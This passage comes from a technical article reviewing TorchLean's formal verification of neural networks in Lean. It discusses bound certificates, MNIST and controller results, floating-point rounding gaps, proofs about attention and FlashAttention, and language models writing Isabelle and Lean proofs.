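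1. It confirms that the node exists in the graph, that its shape is right and that it uses only earlier nodes.
2. It recalculates the node's bounds from those of its inputs, using the given α.
3. It compares the result with the bounds in the file.

Finally, it derives the required property, such as $s \le 1$, from the bounds on the output. This file contains bounds that the checker can recalculate one node at a time, unlike a Farkas certificate, which shows that a set of inequalities has no solution. A poor choice of α can make the bounds too loose to prove the property, but they are still correct.

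The file may also declare that a ReLU is always active or always inactive, in which case the checker treats it as linear. If a file declared `h` always active, $s$ would seem to be 1 for every input, although it is 0 at (0, 1). The checker therefore accepts a declaration only if the interval proves it. For `h`, the interval of the sum is [−1, 1], so the checker rejects the file.

This rule is safe, but it means the declarations never add information, because the usual bounds are already exact when the interval shows that a ReLU can't switch. Branch and bound needs bounds that hold only if an undecided ReLU is active, or only if it is inactive, and the format as described doesn't seem to accept them. It does allow a tool to divide the input region into parts with separate bounds, provided the parts cover the whole region.

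George and colleagues prove that interval bounds are correct for whole graphs. For affine bounds, they state the corresponding theorem for a single ReLU and say their coverage of other operations is partly proved. So a bug in the affine calculations is less likely than in an ordinary solver, but the paper's theorems don't rule it out.

### Results on digits and a controller

The main test used 30 properties of fully connected networks that classify MNIST images of handwritten digits, in the format of the VNN-COMP competition.

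| Where the calculation ran | Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | affine bounds | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean, with slopes from outside | affine bounds | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| Outside tool, ordinary processor | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| Outside tool, graphics processor | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

Lean proved fewer than half as many properties as the outside tool. Importing the optimised slopes saved time but did not prove any more properties, so George and colleagues suggest that Lean also needs to use the tool's better bounds for intermediate nodes or split the proof into cases. The outside results count as TorchLean results only once Lean has recalculated the bounds behind them. None of these methods looks for counterexamples, so some of the 17 properties that no method proved may be false.

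The word "proved" is also too strong for the six Lean results. The runs used Lean's ordinary 64-bit floats, which are fast because compiled code outside the logic does the arithmetic. Lean's kernel can't calculate with these numbers or reason about them. When the checker reports success, a program has returned "safe", but the kernel has not accepted a theorem. Someone would still have to prove that the compiled program calculated correctly and that rounding never made a bound too tight. Another package on Reservoir, Lean's package index, offers the same choice between a fast mode, which requires users to trust Lean's compiler and runtime as well as the kernel, and checking everything in the kernel, which may take much longer.

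In a second test, George and colleagues used a linear classifier for 8 × 8 pixel images of digits. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and for 318 of them the Lean checker confirmed that changing every pixel by up to 0.02 can't alter the class. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. The paper doesn't specify which kind of float these checks used.

Some of the other 31 correctly classified images may be just as robust. The checker compares the lowest possible score of the right class with the highest possible score of each rival, although the same altered image may not produce both. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 5 for the right class and 4 for a rival. Darkening or lightening it by 0.02 changes the scores by 0.1 and 0.08 in the same direction, so the lead shrinks by at most 0.02, but the checker's bounds allow for 0.18. Since the classifier is linear, bounding the difference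 between the two scores directly would give the exact answer with little extra computation.

The third test was about a controller that should bring a system to rest. The usual proof needs a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and falls as the system moves. The energy of a Hopfield network plays a similar role. Whether $V$ falls depends on its gradient, so the theorem about backpropagation applies. One stage of the workflow searches for states where the conditions fail and retrains the networks on them.

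With the same starting weights, this stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in Lean, some 80,000 times as long. The Lean run used TorchLean's own model of 32-bit floats, which computes every bit of every operation in software. It is useful for a final check but far too slow for training. In Python, 9 of the 10 candidate states had a positive loss, compared with 7 in Lean.

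Lean also calculated that the loss on a small region is at most about 0.187. If a positive loss means that a condition fails, as is usual in this kind of search, an upper bound above zero doesn't show that the controller is stable.

### When a true theorem fails on a real device

The first section proved that $y + x_1 \ge 1$ for the example network, but this is false on a device with 32-bit floats. For example, when $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the device stores $x_1$ as the nearest float, which is about 0.1000000015. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.8999999985, which the device rounds to the nearest float, 0.8999999762. The exact sum of the stored input and the output is then about 0.9999999776. If the device does this addition itself, it rounds the sum to 1, so the violation doesn't show up in the result.

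The theorem $y \le 1$ survives, since 1 minus a non-negative number never rounds to more than 1. So the danger lies in claims with no margin. For the other claim, we can calculate the margin it needs by adding up the rounding errors. Both subtractions in the network give results between −1 and 1, where rounding to 32 bits causes an error of at most $2^{-25}$. ReLU causes no rounding error and can't enlarge an existing one. The output is therefore off by at most $2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006, and the device satisfies

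$$y + x_1 \;\ge\; 1 - 2^{-24}$$

For proofs of this kind, TorchLean includes a model in which every operation calculates the exact real result and then rounds it. An error this small doesn't matter for the Segway, whose tolerance is 0.085. But in deeper networks, large weights can magnify errors from layer to layer, and an attacker can search for inputs with almost no margin, as Jia and Rinard did.

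If a program calculates both ends of an interval with ordinary rounding, the interval can exclude the true result. For example, 1 − 0.1000000015 becomes the single point 0.8999999762, which is slightly too low. TorchLean's 32-bit intervals round the lower end down and the upper end up, which gives [0.8999999762, 0.9000000358]. George and colleagues prove that the interval contains the true result for each individual operation. The MNIST runs did not use these intervals.

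Some floating-point failures are large. Computing softmax directly for the scores 100 and 0 starts with $e^{100}$, which exceeds the largest 32-bit float. The device records it as infinity, divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". Subtracting the largest score from all scores first avoids this. The two formulas are equal over the real numbers, so a proof about real numbers applies equally to the safe program and the broken one.

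For such cases, TorchLean has the bit-by-bit model from the controller test, which includes infinities and other special values. George and colleagues prove that it agrees with the simpler rounding model for basic arithmetic as long as every result is finite. One can therefore run a network in the bit-by-bit model and reason about its errors in the rounding model.

The TorchLean paper cites two studies from 2025 to show why this matters. In *No soundness in the real world*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued network and still be wrong about the deployed one. More encouragingly, Hwang and colleagues proved that, for a suitably rounded target function, one can build a floating-point network on which the interval method gives the exact range of outputs. This shows that intervals are not too loose in principle, but it doesn't help with an already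 trained network. TorchLean states this exactness property without claiming it for arbitrary networks.

In TorchLean, the match between the hardware and the model is still an assumption. A processor may round once instead of twice when it multiplies and adds, replace very small numbers with zero, or add numbers in a different order. The floating-point standard also leaves functions such as $e^x$ and tanh largely to software libraries, so two devices that follow it can give different results. A theorem about a device has to state this assumption, which nobody has yet proved for a particular device.

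### Attention is not a safety property

Language models are built from attention operations, in which each word's new representation is a weighted average over the words of the text. Three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are calculated from the words, and the operation is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of each row of $Q$. The mask $M$ gives some words a weight of zero. A model that writes text one word at a time must ignore later words, so the first word may use only itself, the second may use the first two, and so on. A mistake in the mask lets the model see the words it should predict, which makes it look better in training than it is. TorchLean makes the mask part of the definition, so one can state and prove that later words don't affect earlier outputs.

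FlashAttention computes attention faster by working through the matrices in small blocks. George and colleagues prove that their FlashAttention operator equals ordinary attention. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because, in the code sketch they print, the definition of the fast operator calls the ordinary one and ignores the block sizes. Lean therefore accepts the equality by definition. A proof about the real algorithm would need to show that combining partial results block by block gives the same weighted average. George and colleagues state that they don't verify the program that runs on the graphics processor.

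TorchLean's theorem about derivatives covers attention and some larger parts of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It doesn't yet cover complete GPT-style models or the masked blocks they use.

These results concern whether a program computes the intended formula. They don't show that a language model is safe, because a model can compute attention perfectly and still give dangerous instructions. A safety proof would need a precise definition of a dangerous answer, which is much harder to write than "the car stays within 3 units of the centre". It would also have to establish a property of billions of trained weights.

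### Proofs written by language models

Language models may matter more to this field for writing proofs than as networks to verify. Long proofs, such as those about the vancomycin device and Hopfield networks, take people a lot of work. An unreliable model also does little harm when writing proofs, because the kernel rejects every wrong step.

In *IsaMini*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models write proofs in Isabelle. Isabelle's usual proof language imitates mathematical prose, and models make mistakes with its many near-synonyms, such as "also" and "moreover", which have different technical effects. Xu and colleagues designed a simpler language with five core commands, translated about 85% of the proofs in the Archive of Formal Proofs into it, and trained two models on the translations. Each model writes an outline of intermediate claims, and Isabelle's automatic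 tools fill in the steps between them.

The test consisted of about 3,000 randomly chosen theorems from the same archive, which also covers program verification and computer security. The best model proved 69.1% of them on the first attempt and 79.2% within eight attempts. The best earlier result was 71.0%. The simpler language raised the success rate by up to 29% and reduced reasoning errors as well as syntax errors.

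These theorems were easier than a new verification project in that a person had already written the definitions, chosen the intermediate lemmas and stated each theorem correctly. The models didn't have to find the right invariant for the car, $|p + v + w| < 2$.

The models have improved since then, but the most prominent results are in pure mathematics. Lean's timeline for spring 2026 lists a new proof about Ramsey numbers that OpenAI found with one of its models and verified in Lean, and autonomous proofs of nine Erdős problems by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. A system that can solve open problems should be able to prove most of the lemmas in this field, which are long but rarely deep. This is an inference, and it may not hold because neural network verification depends on large definitions and specialised libraries that mathematical problems often don't need. Research has also concentrated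 on mathematics. Of the 46 papers on the subject that Xu and colleagues surveyed, 30 dealt only with competition problems and nine with applications in computer science.

Mistakes in the statements would also matter more if proofs took less work to write. The kernel would accept a proof about a car whose normalisation formula is missing its brackets, or about a patient whose absorption and elimination rates are swapped. If a language model writes the definitions as well as the proofs, a person still has to compare the definitions with the device.
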